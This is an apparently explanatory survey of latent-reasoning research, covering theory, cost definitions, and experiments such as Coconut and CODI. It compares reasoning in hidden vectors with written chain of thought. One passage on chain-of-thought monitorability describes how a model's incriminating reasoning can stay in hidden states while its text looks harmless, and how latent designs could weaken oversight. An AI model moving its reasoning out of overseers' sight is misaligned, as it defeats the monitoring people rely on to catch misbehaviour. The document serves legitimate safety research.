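# What latent-reasoning experiments show about the cost of reasoning in natural language

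## Reasoning in words, reasoning in vectors, and how to define the cost

A large language model is a program that continues text. It usually does better on a hard problem if it first writes out intermediate steps, which are called its chain of thought (CoT). People can read the chain of thought because it is in ordinary language, but ordinary language may be a slow or narrow medium for a computation that runs on long lists of numbers. A growing line of research builds models that carry some of their reasoning forward as numbers instead of text, which is called latent reasoning. These experiments bear on the language cost, which is the performance a model loses, at a fixed budget, when it must reason in natural language.

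### How a model computes, and why writing helps

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents it. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer combines the current vector with information from earlier positions and outputs a new vector, called a hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model used in the experiments in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026), has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token and adds it to the text. One run through the layers is a forward pass, and the next pass starts from the embedding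 of the token just picked.

A model has the same number of layers however hard the question is, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute in a single pass. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text. Layer 10 at a later position can use what layer 9 computed at an earlier one, but not what layer 20 computed there. Only the chosen token goes from the top layer back to the bottom. One task that runs into this limit is squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by some large integer each time. Each square depends on the one before it, and nobody knows a general shortcut, so with enough rounds the task needs more steps than any fixed number of layers can compute in one pass. A model that writes down each result can read it back and start the next round at layer 1.

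*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit using serial depth, the number of computation steps that must happen one after another. For example, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because a machine can add them in pairs at the same time. The paper gives an upper bound of 11,662 steps per token for Google's Gemma 3 27B at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to that bound, while writing a thousand tokens multiplies the available depth by up to a thousand.

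*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a matching theorem about transformers, the standard architecture just described. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems within reach of very shallow logic circuits. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. The theorem establishes that some setting of the model's weights could do this, but not that training will find that setting. Even so, it means that reasoning in words already increases the amount of serial computation a transformer can do. If reasoning in vectors has an advantage, it must come from using fewer steps, or steps that take less computation or carry more information.

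The same bottleneck underlies the case for readable reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a task needs more serial computation than one pass allows, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, where a person or another program can look for an intent to misbehave. The paper describes such monitoring as imperfect, since incriminating reasoning can stay in the hidden states while the text looks harmless, and lists latent architectures among the changes that could undermine it. Experts interviewed for the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagree about whether those architectures will take over. The size of the language cost matters here because developers can keep readable reasoning with little sacrifice if the cost is small, but each has a competitive reason to abandon it if the cost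 is large. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a related "monitorability tax", the extra computation or slightly lower capability that comes with running a smaller model for longer because it is easier to monitor, and adds that accepting this tax may become necessary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is already substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors, for reasons that are still unclear.

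### Four ways to reason without readable text

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, reduce the contrast to a pair of formulas. In simplified form, a written chain follows

next token = Decode(Transform(current state, context))

and a latent one follows

next thought = Transform(current thought, context).

Decode is the step that turns a hidden state into one token. Current methods drop or alter that step in four main ways.

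With **continuous thoughts**, the model takes its final hidden state as the next input, in place of a word embedding. Coconut, a 2024 system from Meta, is the standard example. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers has room for 40,960 bits, some 2,700 times as many. The hidden-state figure is an upper limit, and a trained model may use only a small part of that capacity for useful information.

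**Soft tokens** stay closer to words. Suppose a model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%. Ordinary decoding picks one and discards the other. A soft-token method feeds in 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "multiply", so both options carry into the next step. (Some versions add random noise to the embedding instead.) Although the mixture is made from the embeddings of ordinary words, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, do not count it as language, on the grounds that the model never saw such an input when it learned from text.

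With **abstract tokens**, the model still picks a single discrete symbol at each step, but from a set of new symbols that have no meaning in any human language and acquire a use only through training. Each step can carry only about as much information as a word, but a reader can no longer look up what the symbol means.

In a **looped transformer**, or recurrent-depth model, each token passes through the same block of layers several times before the model produces the next token. Looping adds depth between tokens, but the model can still write an ordinary chain of thought. Looping therefore reduces reasoning in language only to the extent that the model writes less. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) combined one extra loop with written reasoning in a coding model and found a larger gain than the sum of the gains from each alone.

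| Method | What the next step receives | Picks a single symbol? | Human vocabulary? | Wordiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | one word or word fragment | yes | yes | full, unless training shortens it |
| Continuous thoughts | a hidden state | no | no | mostly gone |
| Soft tokens | a mixture of word embeddings, or a noisy one | no | as ingredients only | largely remains |
| Abstract tokens | one invented symbol | yes | no | usually much reduced |
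| Looped layers | a hidden state within a token, a word between tokens | yes, after looping | yes | falls only if the model writes less |

Sheffield and colleagues count how much computation each method can do hidden from a reader. In a written chain of any length, at most one forward pass is hidden at a time. With a thousand continuous thoughts in a row, a thousand passes are hidden, and the count grows the same way for soft and abstract tokens. Looping the entire stack k times multiplies the hidden depth by k. That increase may be modest, since running 60 layers twice is about as deep as running 120 layers once.

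Wordiness should be considered separately because a model can reduce it while still reasoning in language. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Language*, distinguish "expressive redundancy", the many tokens that grammar requires but the reasoning does not, from a "semantic bottleneck", the loss that comes from forcing a continuous state into a fixed vocabulary. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, go further and argue that most tokens in a written chain serve coherence more than content. More concise writing would remove the redundancy. One training example in Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, uses five sentences to solve a problem about orange trees that must earn $80. The same solution can be written as two short equations that anyone can read, 4 × 2 = 8 and 80 / 8 = 10. Showing that a latent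 method is faster than writing the five sentences does not show that it is faster than writing the equations.

It therefore matters what counts as language. Sheffield and colleagues use a broad definition that includes code, structured data, and even text that has become hard to follow during training, provided the symbols started out with their human meanings. Text that nobody can follow is of little use for monitoring, so the definition used here must also require that people can read the reasoning, however terse it is.

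### Defining the cost

For a given model size, set of training data and budget, let U be the best score any system could reach, however it reasons, and let L be the best score a system could reach if it had to reason in readable language. The accuracy cost of language is U − L. It cannot be negative, because every system considered for L is also considered for U.

The cost can also be defined as the extra resources a developer needs for written reasoning to match the accuracy of unrestricted reasoning. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters scored 68.41% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems, when it reasoned in sentences. A looped version scored 68.13%, a negligible difference. The written chain took 963.6 milliseconds of thinking time, nearly seven times the looped version's 140.8.

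These two forms can make the same cost look small or large. If doubling the length of a written chain raises accuracy by only one point, then an accuracy cost of one point corresponds to a budget cost of a factor of two. Where accuracy has levelled off, a cost that barely shows on a benchmark can still double a company's computing bill.

### What an observed gap contains

No experiment observes U or L. What an experiment has is one latent system and one written baseline, and each falls short of the best that its kind could do. Call the shortfall of the language baseline a and the shortfall of the latent method b, neither of them negative. The written system scores L − a and the latent system scores U − b. Subtracting,

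(U − b) − (L − a) = (U − L) + a − b,

or in words:

**observed gap = true cost + shortfall of the language baseline − shortfall of the latent method.**

The shortfall b covers everything that keeps the latent system below U, including whatever it loses by giving up words, since a system that can reason only in vectors may well do worse than one that writes. Some invented scores show how little we can infer from the gap alone.

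| Invented case | U | L | True cost | Written system | Latent system | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak language baseline | 80 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Equal shortfalls | 86 | 80 | 6 | 75 | 81 | +6 |
| Immature latent method | 90 | 80 | 10 | 79 | 74 | −5 |

When the language baseline is weak, the latent system wins by six points even though the cost of reasoning in language is zero. When both systems fall equally short of their best performance, the latent system also wins by six points, but the whole gap is the cost of language. When the latent method is immature, it loses by five points even though the cost of language is ten points.

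The identity puts limits on the true cost. Since b is at least zero, the true cost is at least the observed gap minus a. Since a is at least zero, it is at most the observed gap plus b. If a latent method beats a thoroughly tuned written baseline, that is therefore evidence of a real cost. Evidence that the cost is small is harder to get, because it requires a reason to think that the latent method is close to the best of its kind.

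A language baseline can fall well short of what the same model can achieve. Ouali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, to solve GSM8K problems by writing out a chain of reasoning, and it reached 59.7% accuracy. Kuzina and colleagues had reported 50.6% for the same kind of baseline on the same model. A latent method that scored 55% would beat the older baseline by 4.4 points but lose to the newer one by 4.7. Chance adds a smaller error, because GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and a system whose true accuracy is 60% can easily score two points above or below that.

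The shortfall is probably larger for latent reasoning, though nobody can measure it directly. Models learn written reasoning from a vast amount of human text, and a training example can specify each token of a correct solution, but there is no equivalent reference for what a hidden state should be. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) identifies this as the central difficulty of training. According to the paper, without a staged schedule the model tends to learn vectors that link surface features of the question to an answer, and it doesn't develop multi-step reasoning.

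### Units of budget

The identity presupposes that both systems had the same budget. If the latent system had more, part of its lead comes from the extra computation. Even *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), which argues that the real reasoning happens in hidden states, accepts that the amount of serial computation itself drives performance. But "the same budget" can mean several things. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) showed that common measures of cost can rank the same models in opposite orders, and that authors can mislead, perhaps unknowingly, by reporting only the favorable measures.

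Tokens are the usual unit of reasoning cost. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of school examination questions, counts them because each generated token corresponds to one forward pass and one billed unit. Latent reasoning breaks that correspondence, because a continuous thought takes a forward pass but produces no text, and a looped token passes through the same layers several times. Counting only the latent steps can also understate the computation. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) describes a model that took one latent step on a GSM8K problem and then wrote 28 tokens, including three explicit calculations. With the latent step and two special marker tokens, the total was 31.

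Counts of arithmetic operations can be compared across designs, but reducing the operations in one part of a model may barely speed up the whole. Choosing a word from a vocabulary of 150,000 with hidden states of 1,536 numbers takes about 460 million operations. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) replaces that choice, during reasoning, with a mixture over about 16,000 components. This cuts the operations for this step about fivefold, but generation as a whole became only about 5% faster.

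Elapsed time depends heavily on how many passes must run in sequence, and *LatentRAG* (2026), a document-search system, notes that extra hardware cannot easily shorten such a sequence. Rankings by time and by tokens can differ greatly. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked 14 models by efficiency on GSM8K in both ways, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.27, though it was 0.90 on a set of logic problems. Memory limits how many users one machine can serve at once. Training compute is counted separately because it is used once and spread over all later use of the model. Latent methods differ widely in how much they need, and *Sep-Latent* (2026) reports substantially lower training costs than Coconut at competitive accuracy.

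Grau García and colleagues measured several of these units on one pair of systems. Their latent method gives the model 64 vectors, which it refines together in two passes before writing the answer. Averaged over four sets of coding problems, it was about as accurate as a version that reasons in text (63.6% against 63.2%). The latent system took 0.06 seconds to reason and 11.5 seconds in total, while the text version took 2.47 and 15.2. The latent system also used 1.9 times the memory and 1.6 times the arithmetic. These measurements were taken with one request at a time on one processor, which favors parallel work because the hardware would otherwise be partly idle. The comparison suggests that reasoning in language costs about a third more when measured in total seconds, but it costs less when measured in arithmetic. Since the true cost of language cannot be negative, the arithmetic result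 reflects the latent method's own shortfall.

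## Theory: what vectors can represent that words cannot

### The bandwidth argument

The most familiar argument that language limits reasoning is about bandwidth, the amount of information one step can pass to the next. A model that picks one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an online essay about whether AI companies will switch to reasoning in vectors ("neuralese"), quotes this argument from the scenario forecast *AI 2027*. One token holds about as much information as a single 16-bit number, while the vectors inside a model contain thousands of such numbers.

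The ratio of about 2,700 given earlier, from *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, is weak evidence about performance. It would carry over to performance only if a model could fill the whole vector with useful information and read it back reliably, and if the next step needed that much information and it was not available elsewhere.

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of software tools, defines the capacity of a vector as the number of coordinates that vary independently times log₂ of the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of a vector's 2,560 coordinates vary independently and that noise leaves four distinguishable values in each. The vector then holds 200 × 2 = 400 bits, about 24 times the maximum of 17 bits for a token. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that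 grammar and meaning rule out most sequences of tokens, so real reasoning text carries much less than 17 bits per token.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a model can read from one input vector. They froze the model, put a single adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector to make the model reproduce the text. An input vector in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has 2,048 16-bit numbers, which can nominally hold 32,768 bits. The tuned vectors supplied about 2,120 bits, or 6.5% of that. The figure was nearly the same for published books, recent fan fiction and random words, which suggests that the limit comes from the model rather than the texts. Vectors tuned for the larger Llama-3.1-8B supplied about 4,870 bits.

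Even these figures overstate what a reasoning model can fit into a vector, because the researchers tuned each vector separately for one text. A reasoning model has to compute its vector in a single pass, as a trained text encoder does, and Kuratov and colleagues note that such encoders rarely fit more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) also found a limit in Llama 3.2-1B, where the information in a layer's hidden states rises as the preceding text gets longer and then levels off.

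A model that reasons in words also passes information forward through attention, the mechanism by which each layer collects information from earlier positions. The hidden states computed at all earlier positions remain available after the model picks a word. Only results from the upper layers have to pass through a token before the lower layers can use them.

How much this hurts depends on how much information the lower layers need. In the repeated-squaring task described earlier, each round needs only the number from the round before. If that number is always below 100,000, one token can hold it, and a vector with 2,700 times the capacity would make no difference. Wide vectors should help more when the next step has to build on many intermediate results at once, as in a search.

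### Many paths in one vector

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one such search, graph reachability. A graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by links, which in this problem run one way. The model receives the links, a starting node and two candidate destinations, and must pick the one that can be reached from the start.

An example graph has the links A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G, F→H and X→Y. The start is A and the candidates are H and Y. In the proof, each continuous thought is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes reachable so far, scaled to a fixed length.

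| Step | Nodes reachable from A | Continuous thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | A, B, C | (A + B + C) / √3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | (A + B + … + G) / √7 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | (A + B + … + H) / √8 |

After three steps the vector contains H but not Y, so comparing it with the two candidates' embeddings gives the answer. A chain that follows one path at a time has to choose between B and C first. If it guesses at every fork, it has a one-in-four chance of going through C and F to H. Otherwise it reaches a dead end and has to back up.

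The proof gives explicit parameters for a transformer with two layers. The first layer copies both ends of each link into one position, so that a single vector represents A→B. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose starting node it contains, and adds the nodes at the far ends. A filter then deletes any node with a very small weight, which is likely to be noise, and gives the remaining nodes equal weights. Each pass extends the search by one link along every path.

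The number of continuous thoughts required is the graph's diameter, D, which is the greatest distance between two connected nodes by the shortest route. The best known method for written reasoning by a transformer with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps on a graph with n nodes. For a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 8, that means 8 continuous thoughts compared with roughly 10,000 written steps.

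However, n² steps is only the best result anyone had found for a written chain. Zhu, Hao and colleagues did not prove that a chain needs that many, and they leave the question to future work. On the small graph above, a chain could list the reachable nodes in order (B, C, D, E, F, G, H), which takes seven tokens, compared with three vectors. So the theorem shows that vectors can search quickly, but it doesn't establish how much slower words have to be.

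It also assumes that every node has its own token, that the input has a maximum length, and that the embeddings are all perpendicular to one another so that they do not interfere. The last assumption requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. For 100,000 tokens, that is about 50 times the width of Qwen3-1.7B, although embeddings that are only nearly perpendicular would need fewer dimensions.

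In an accompanying experiment, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts answered nearly all of a set of reachability questions correctly. Models that wrote out their reasoning scored about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve, where guessing would give 50%. Both kinds of model learned from examples that show only the correct path. Such examples contain no backtracking for the writing models to learn from, so some of the gap is probably due to a weak language baseline. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training could lead a model to the superposition method, but only experiments can show whether trained models use it.

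### The width that superposition needs

Each additional path takes up room in the vector. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much room is needed in CoT2, a soft-token method. For the model to reliably read back B states out of v possible ones, the vector's length must be at least proportional to B × log(v/B) in the worst case. Ignoring the constant factor and using base-2 logarithms, a vector of 2,560 numbers could hold about 300 out of 100,000 states. That is many more than one word can name, but a search whose paths double at every step would pass 300 at the ninth step.

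In CoT2's main test problem, the number of possibilities doubles at each step. The model has to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best choice is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. There are two possible running totals after the first number, four after the second and eight after the third, and CoT2 can carry a mixture of all of them. The paper proves that a single-layer transformer can solve the problem for n numbers if its vectors have length 2ⁿ⁺¹ + n + 2, which is 38 for four numbers and more than two million for twenty. The exponential growth in combinations therefore increases the length of the vector instead of the length of a search.

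Small trained models depended on width in a similar way. They were tested on lists of four numbers, which have 16 possible sign combinations. With vectors of length 16, a model trained to track all 16 combinations reached 55.3% accuracy, no better than the 55.5% of a model trained on a single written path, while a model trained to track eight reached 67.4%. With vectors of length 32, the model tracking all 16 combinations reached 98.9%, compared with 84.9% for the model trained on a single path.

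Gozeten and colleagues also compared CoT2 with sampling several written chains and pooling their answers. In one version of CoT2, the model samples K tokens at each step and averages their embeddings. They proved that one such chain estimates the distribution of final answers about as well as K separate written chains. If the model uses its exact probabilities instead of sampling, a single chain gives the distribution exactly.

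The proof assumes that each step depends only on the question and the latest token, and that a mixture of tokens produces the same mixture of their predictions. If a model gives "add" 60% and "multiply" 40%, its next prediction would have to be 60% of what would follow "add" plus 40% of what would follow "multiply". The hand-built solution to the sign problem behaves this way, but there is no reason to expect a large language model to do so, because it reads its whole chain and transforms its inputs nonlinearly.

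Even when the assumption holds, the benefit is the same as that of taking a vote among written chains. If only one chain in a thousand would reach the right answer, the mixture gives that answer a weight of one in a thousand. A developer can also take such a vote by running K written chains in parallel, which requires about K times the computation but not necessarily much more time.

### Parallel work

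The reachability theorem leaves open whether a better written method exists. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove a limit on what short written chains can do. They describe a problem as a network of operations. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence where each operation needs the previous one's result. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs, for example, takes 1,023 additions (the size) in 10 rounds (the depth).

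A written chain can work through the network one operation per token, so it needs more steps as the network's size grows. A latent model, which feeds back its hidden states, can complete a whole layer of the network in one step, so its number of steps grows with the network's depth. In this construction, the latent model's parameter count also has to grow with the network's size.

These results show how many steps are enough. To show that written chains cannot always match latent reasoning in the same number of steps, Xu and Sato consider logic circuits of manageable size that finish in about (log n)ᵏ rounds on an input of length n. A latent model can solve every problem these circuits can solve in (log n)ᵏ steps. A written chain with that many tokens can solve only problems that such circuits finish in about (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ rounds, even if the model's vectors are just as wide. The proof divides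 the chain into blocks of log n tokens and uses an earlier result that a circuit with a fixed number of rounds can compute anything a chain this short can. The gap is real if circuits with more rounds can solve more problems, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

A long enough written chain can still solve all of these problems, so the disadvantage the theorem establishes is in the number of steps. The proof would apply equally to invented symbols, which means the result is about picking one discrete symbol at a time, whether or not the symbols are readable words.

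Fewer steps do not necessarily mean less arithmetic. A looped transformer recomputes every position in each loop, while a model that writes out its reasoning stores its earlier results and computes only the newest position. Xu and Sato defend comparing the two methods by number of steps, arguing that much of the time in a written chain goes to fetching stored results from memory, so a step takes about as long in both methods.

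They also trained small models on problems of this kind. One task was to work out the combined effect of 64 operations from a mathematical group, applied in sequence. A looped model got every case right with 6 loops. A written chain did so with 32 tokens but scored 0.8% with 16. Another task was to decide whether one node of a 32-node graph leads to another. A looped model scored 99.0% with 6 loops, while a written chain scored 88.2% with 32 tokens and 100% with 64.

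### Random choices

Written reasoning has an advantage when a problem calls for randomness. One example is estimating how many settings of some yes-or-no variables satisfy a logical formula. There may be too many settings to check them all, but for some types of formula a randomized algorithm can estimate the number well by testing a sample. A model that samples its tokens can run such an algorithm in its chain of thought, because every sampled token is a random choice.

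In latent reasoning as Xu and Sato define it, each vector follows deterministically from the one before, and chance enters only when the model picks the tokens of its answer. They prove that for some problems a written chain of practical length can approximate the number of solutions, or draw solutions evenly from the full set, while latent reasoning of practical length cannot. The proof assumes that some counting problems have a fast randomized approximation but no fast deterministic one. In their graph-coloring experiment, the written chain's answers were spread more evenly over the valid colorings than the looped model's, which were concentrated on a smaller group of them.

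A latent system could avoid this limit by adding random noise to its vectors, as some soft-token methods do, or by writing out part of its reasoning. The limit is therefore a shortfall of deterministic latent designs (b in the earlier identity). It does not reduce U − L, because the best unrestricted system can sample words whenever that helps.

### Small errors

Picking a token also removes small errors. Suppose a model should pass the number 8 to its next step, but its hidden state is slightly off, as if it held 8.1. If "8" is still the most likely token, the model writes 8 and the next step starts from the exact embedding of "8", whereas a continuous thought would pass on the error.

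*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses this idea to explain an odd pattern in the scores of GPT-2, a small 2019 model from OpenAI. Written reasoning scored higher than Coconut on GSM8K (42.9% vs. 34.1%) but lower on ProsQA (77.5% vs. 97.0%), a set of invented logic questions that amount to graph reachability. The paper attributes both differences to how firmly a model commits at each step, measured by the probability of the most likely token.

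When the model gives the leading token a probability of 99%, that token's score, before conversion into a probability, is at least 4.6 higher than the runner-up's. At 60%, the lead can be as small as 0.4, so much less noise can change the choice. Greater certainty therefore helps protect a calculation from noise, but in a search where several next steps are equally valid, a model that puts 99% on one of them has almost stopped considering the others.

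For continuous thoughts, the paper also derives a formula for how errors build up over M steps:

expected squared error = (noise added per step) × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²),

where L is the factor by which one step stretches an error that is already present. If L is 1.2, the total after six steps is 18 times the noise of a single step, and after 20 steps it is more than 3,300 times. If L is 0.8, the total never exceeds 2.8 times. Whether errors become serious therefore depends on whether the steps of a trained model stretch them or shrink them.

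The researchers tested the idea by adding random noise to GPT-2's internal vectors. Written reasoning stayed equally accurate until the noise passed a threshold, then its accuracy dropped sharply. Latent reasoning lost accuracy from the start, and lost it faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA. This supports the claim that arithmetic tolerates less error than search does. It is weaker evidence that such errors caused Coconut's low GSM8K score. The written chains averaged 25 tokens and Coconut used about 8, so Coconut may have done worse because it had fewer steps.

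The theory also simplifies both written and latent reasoning. It assumes that written chains are highly certain at each step, and its main results concern a single chain, although sampling several would restore some of the exploration. It models each latent thought as a function of the previous thought alone, whereas a real model can also attend to the question, which still contains the exact numbers. The paper's proof that latent training fails without a staged schedule assumes most of its conclusion, namely that the vectors a model produces for itself are worse to learn from than ideal ones. In practice, though, Coconut's GSM8K score did fall from 34.1% to 14.4% without the schedule.

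A forum post, *the case against continuous chain of thought neuralese*, goes further and argues that continuous representations inherently cannot make errors identifiable and correctable the way tokens do. The reachability proof contains a counterexample, a filter that deletes weak signals and resets the strong ones to equal weights. This is a form of rounding done entirely inside the vector. A model that reasons in tokens gets this kind of correction automatically, while a latent model would have to learn it.

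### From problem families to real tasks

Theory thus gives good reason to expect that reasoning in words takes more sequential steps than reasoning in vectors on problems that split into many parts a model can work on at the same time. In theory, sampled symbols also beat the simpler latent designs on some problems, such as randomized counting and probably exact arithmetic. The theorems don't establish how large either effect is in a trained model. They describe how the number of steps grows with problem size, mostly leave out constant factors, and rely on weights that training may never find.

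The size of the effect also depends on how many real problems have steps that can be done in parallel. The orange-tree problem from GSM8K takes two calculations, and the second needs the result of the first. Its network has a size of two and a depth of two, so there is no parallel work for a vector to speed up.

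## Fine-tuning experiments that replace written steps with vectors

Researchers start with a pretrained language model, teach it to solve problems in written steps, and then replace those steps with vectors. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design as Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Most later methods modify this design.

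### How Coconut works

Coconut's main experiments use GPT-2. After the question, a marker token switches the model into latent mode, where it feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps, called continuous thoughts. A second marker switches it back to text, and it writes the answer.

The model has no reference thoughts to imitate, so it learns through a curriculum, a training schedule that removes written steps in stages. In one GSM8K question, John's grass grows half an inch a month. Each cut takes it from 4 inches to 2 and costs $100, and the task is to find what he pays per year. The reference solution has four equations: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300.

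| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all four equations and the answer |
| 1 | 2 | the last three equations and the answer |
| 2 | 4 | the last two equations and the answer |
| 3 | 6 | the last equation and the answer |
| 4 | 6 | the answer only |

Each training stage measures error only on the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to reproduce the equation it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text. On the logic problems, Coconut uses one thought per written step, up to six.

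### Scores with and without the vectors

Hao and colleagues also trained versions that each lack part of the method. One keeps the curriculum but puts nothing in place of the removed steps. Another, the pause-token control, keeps the curriculum and fills the gaps with a fixed placeholder token, so the model has extra positions to compute in but no hidden state is fed back. Implicit chain of thought (iCoT), an earlier method from Deng and colleagues, removes the written reasoning a few tokens at a time until the model answers directly. ProntoQA is a second, easier set of invented logic questions.

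| Training | GSM8K | Tokens | ProntoQA | Tokens | ProsQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% | 25.0 | 98.8% | 92.5 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| No reasoning | 16.5% | 2.2 | 93.8% | 3.0 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| iCoT | 30.0% | 2.2 | 99.8% | 3.0 | 98.2% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 99.8% | 9.0 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Pause-token control | 24.1% | 2.2 | 100.0% | 3.0 | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Curriculum, no thoughts | 21.6% | 2.3 | 99.9% | 3.0 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
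| Thoughts, no curriculum | 14.4% | 8.2 | 52.4% | 9.0 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

The token counts include the answer and Coconut's thoughts, but leave out the placeholder tokens.

On ProsQA, Coconut beats written chain-of-thought by 19.5 points. Training with the same curriculum but without the vectors keeps 18.0 of those points. The other 1.5 points are only slightly more than the variation between training runs, and a control that replaces the vectors with pause tokens scores within 0.4 points of Coconut. iCoT, which also uses no vectors, scores higher than Coconut.

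The written baseline was weak, since writing out its reasoning gained GPT-2 less than a point over answering directly. As in the reachability experiment, the training examples show only a correct path, so the model has to choose the first link before it has worked out where the links lead. Hao and colleagues found that it often invented a link or ended at the wrong destination. The curriculum removes the earliest steps first, which probably forces the model to learn to look ahead within a single pass. Omitting the written steps is not enough by itself, since the model trained without any reasoning steps scores only 76.7%.

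These controls also limit how much accuracy a model can lose by reasoning in language on this task. The iCoT model feeds back no hidden states, so, as with a written chain, at most one forward pass of its computation is hidden between tokens. A monitor can read only its answer, but a developer can get its score without latent reasoning. If it counts as a language system, the best language score L is at least about 98.2%. No system can exceed 100%, so reasoning in language lowers GPT-2's accuracy on ProsQA by at most about 1.8 points, subject to the sampling error of a 500-question test.

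Hao and colleagues interpret Coconut's thoughts as a search along several paths. In one example, the model's most probable concept after one thought was "lempus", at 33%. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 87%. Since "rorpus" lies on a different branch, the model evidently had not ruled out that branch after the first thought. This resembles the superposition in the reachability proof. But a model with no thoughts is nearly as accurate on ProsQA, so the task does not require a search spread over several thoughts.

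The results differ for arithmetic. On GSM8K, the curriculum alone raises accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%, placeholder positions raise it to 24.1%, and feeding back hidden states raises it to 34.1%. That last 10.0-point gain is the table's best evidence that the vectors help, though experiments that remove or corrupt trained vectors test this more directly. iCoT reaches 30.0% with a more gradual schedule and no vectors, so a better schedule might account for part of the 10-point gain. Coconut still scores 8.8 points below the written chain.

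Without the curriculum, Coconut never sees written reasoning, and its latent thoughts do not help. It scores slightly below the model with no reasoning on GSM8K and ProsQA, and drops to about the level of guessing on ProntoQA. Training on questions and answers alone did not teach it to use the extra steps, so what it learns about multi-step reasoning comes from the written reasoning in the curriculum.

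The gains are also smaller on larger models. With one thought per step, Coconut raised the GSM8K score from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2-3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3-8B. Hao and colleagues suggest that longer training on language makes it harder to switch to vectors.

### Giving the thoughts closer guidance

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's deficit on GSM8K to its curriculum, because a model can forget what it learned at one stage during the next. CODI replaces the curriculum with distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs or internal states. CODI uses the same network as both teacher and student, and it reads the question in both roles. As the teacher, it then learns to write the reference chain and answer. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts before writing the answer.

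Both versions end with the words "The answer is:", and by the time the teacher reaches the colon, its hidden states reflect the whole written chain. CODI trains the student to match those states in every layer. The quantity it minimizes is

α × (teacher's error) + β × (student's error on the answer) + γ × (distance between their states at the colon),

where α, β and γ set the weight of each part. Shen and colleagues delete the last written step from the teacher's examples. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its states at the colon would contain little of the reasoning.

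With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for a written chain. With Llama 3.2-1B it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6%.

CODI guides only the end of the student's reasoning. *SIM-CoT* (2025) gives each thought its own target, the text of the matching written step. During training, a second network (the decoder) predicts step 1 from thought 1, step 2 from thought 2, and so on, and its errors are used to train the thoughts. Developers discard the decoder after training, so it does not slow the finished model.

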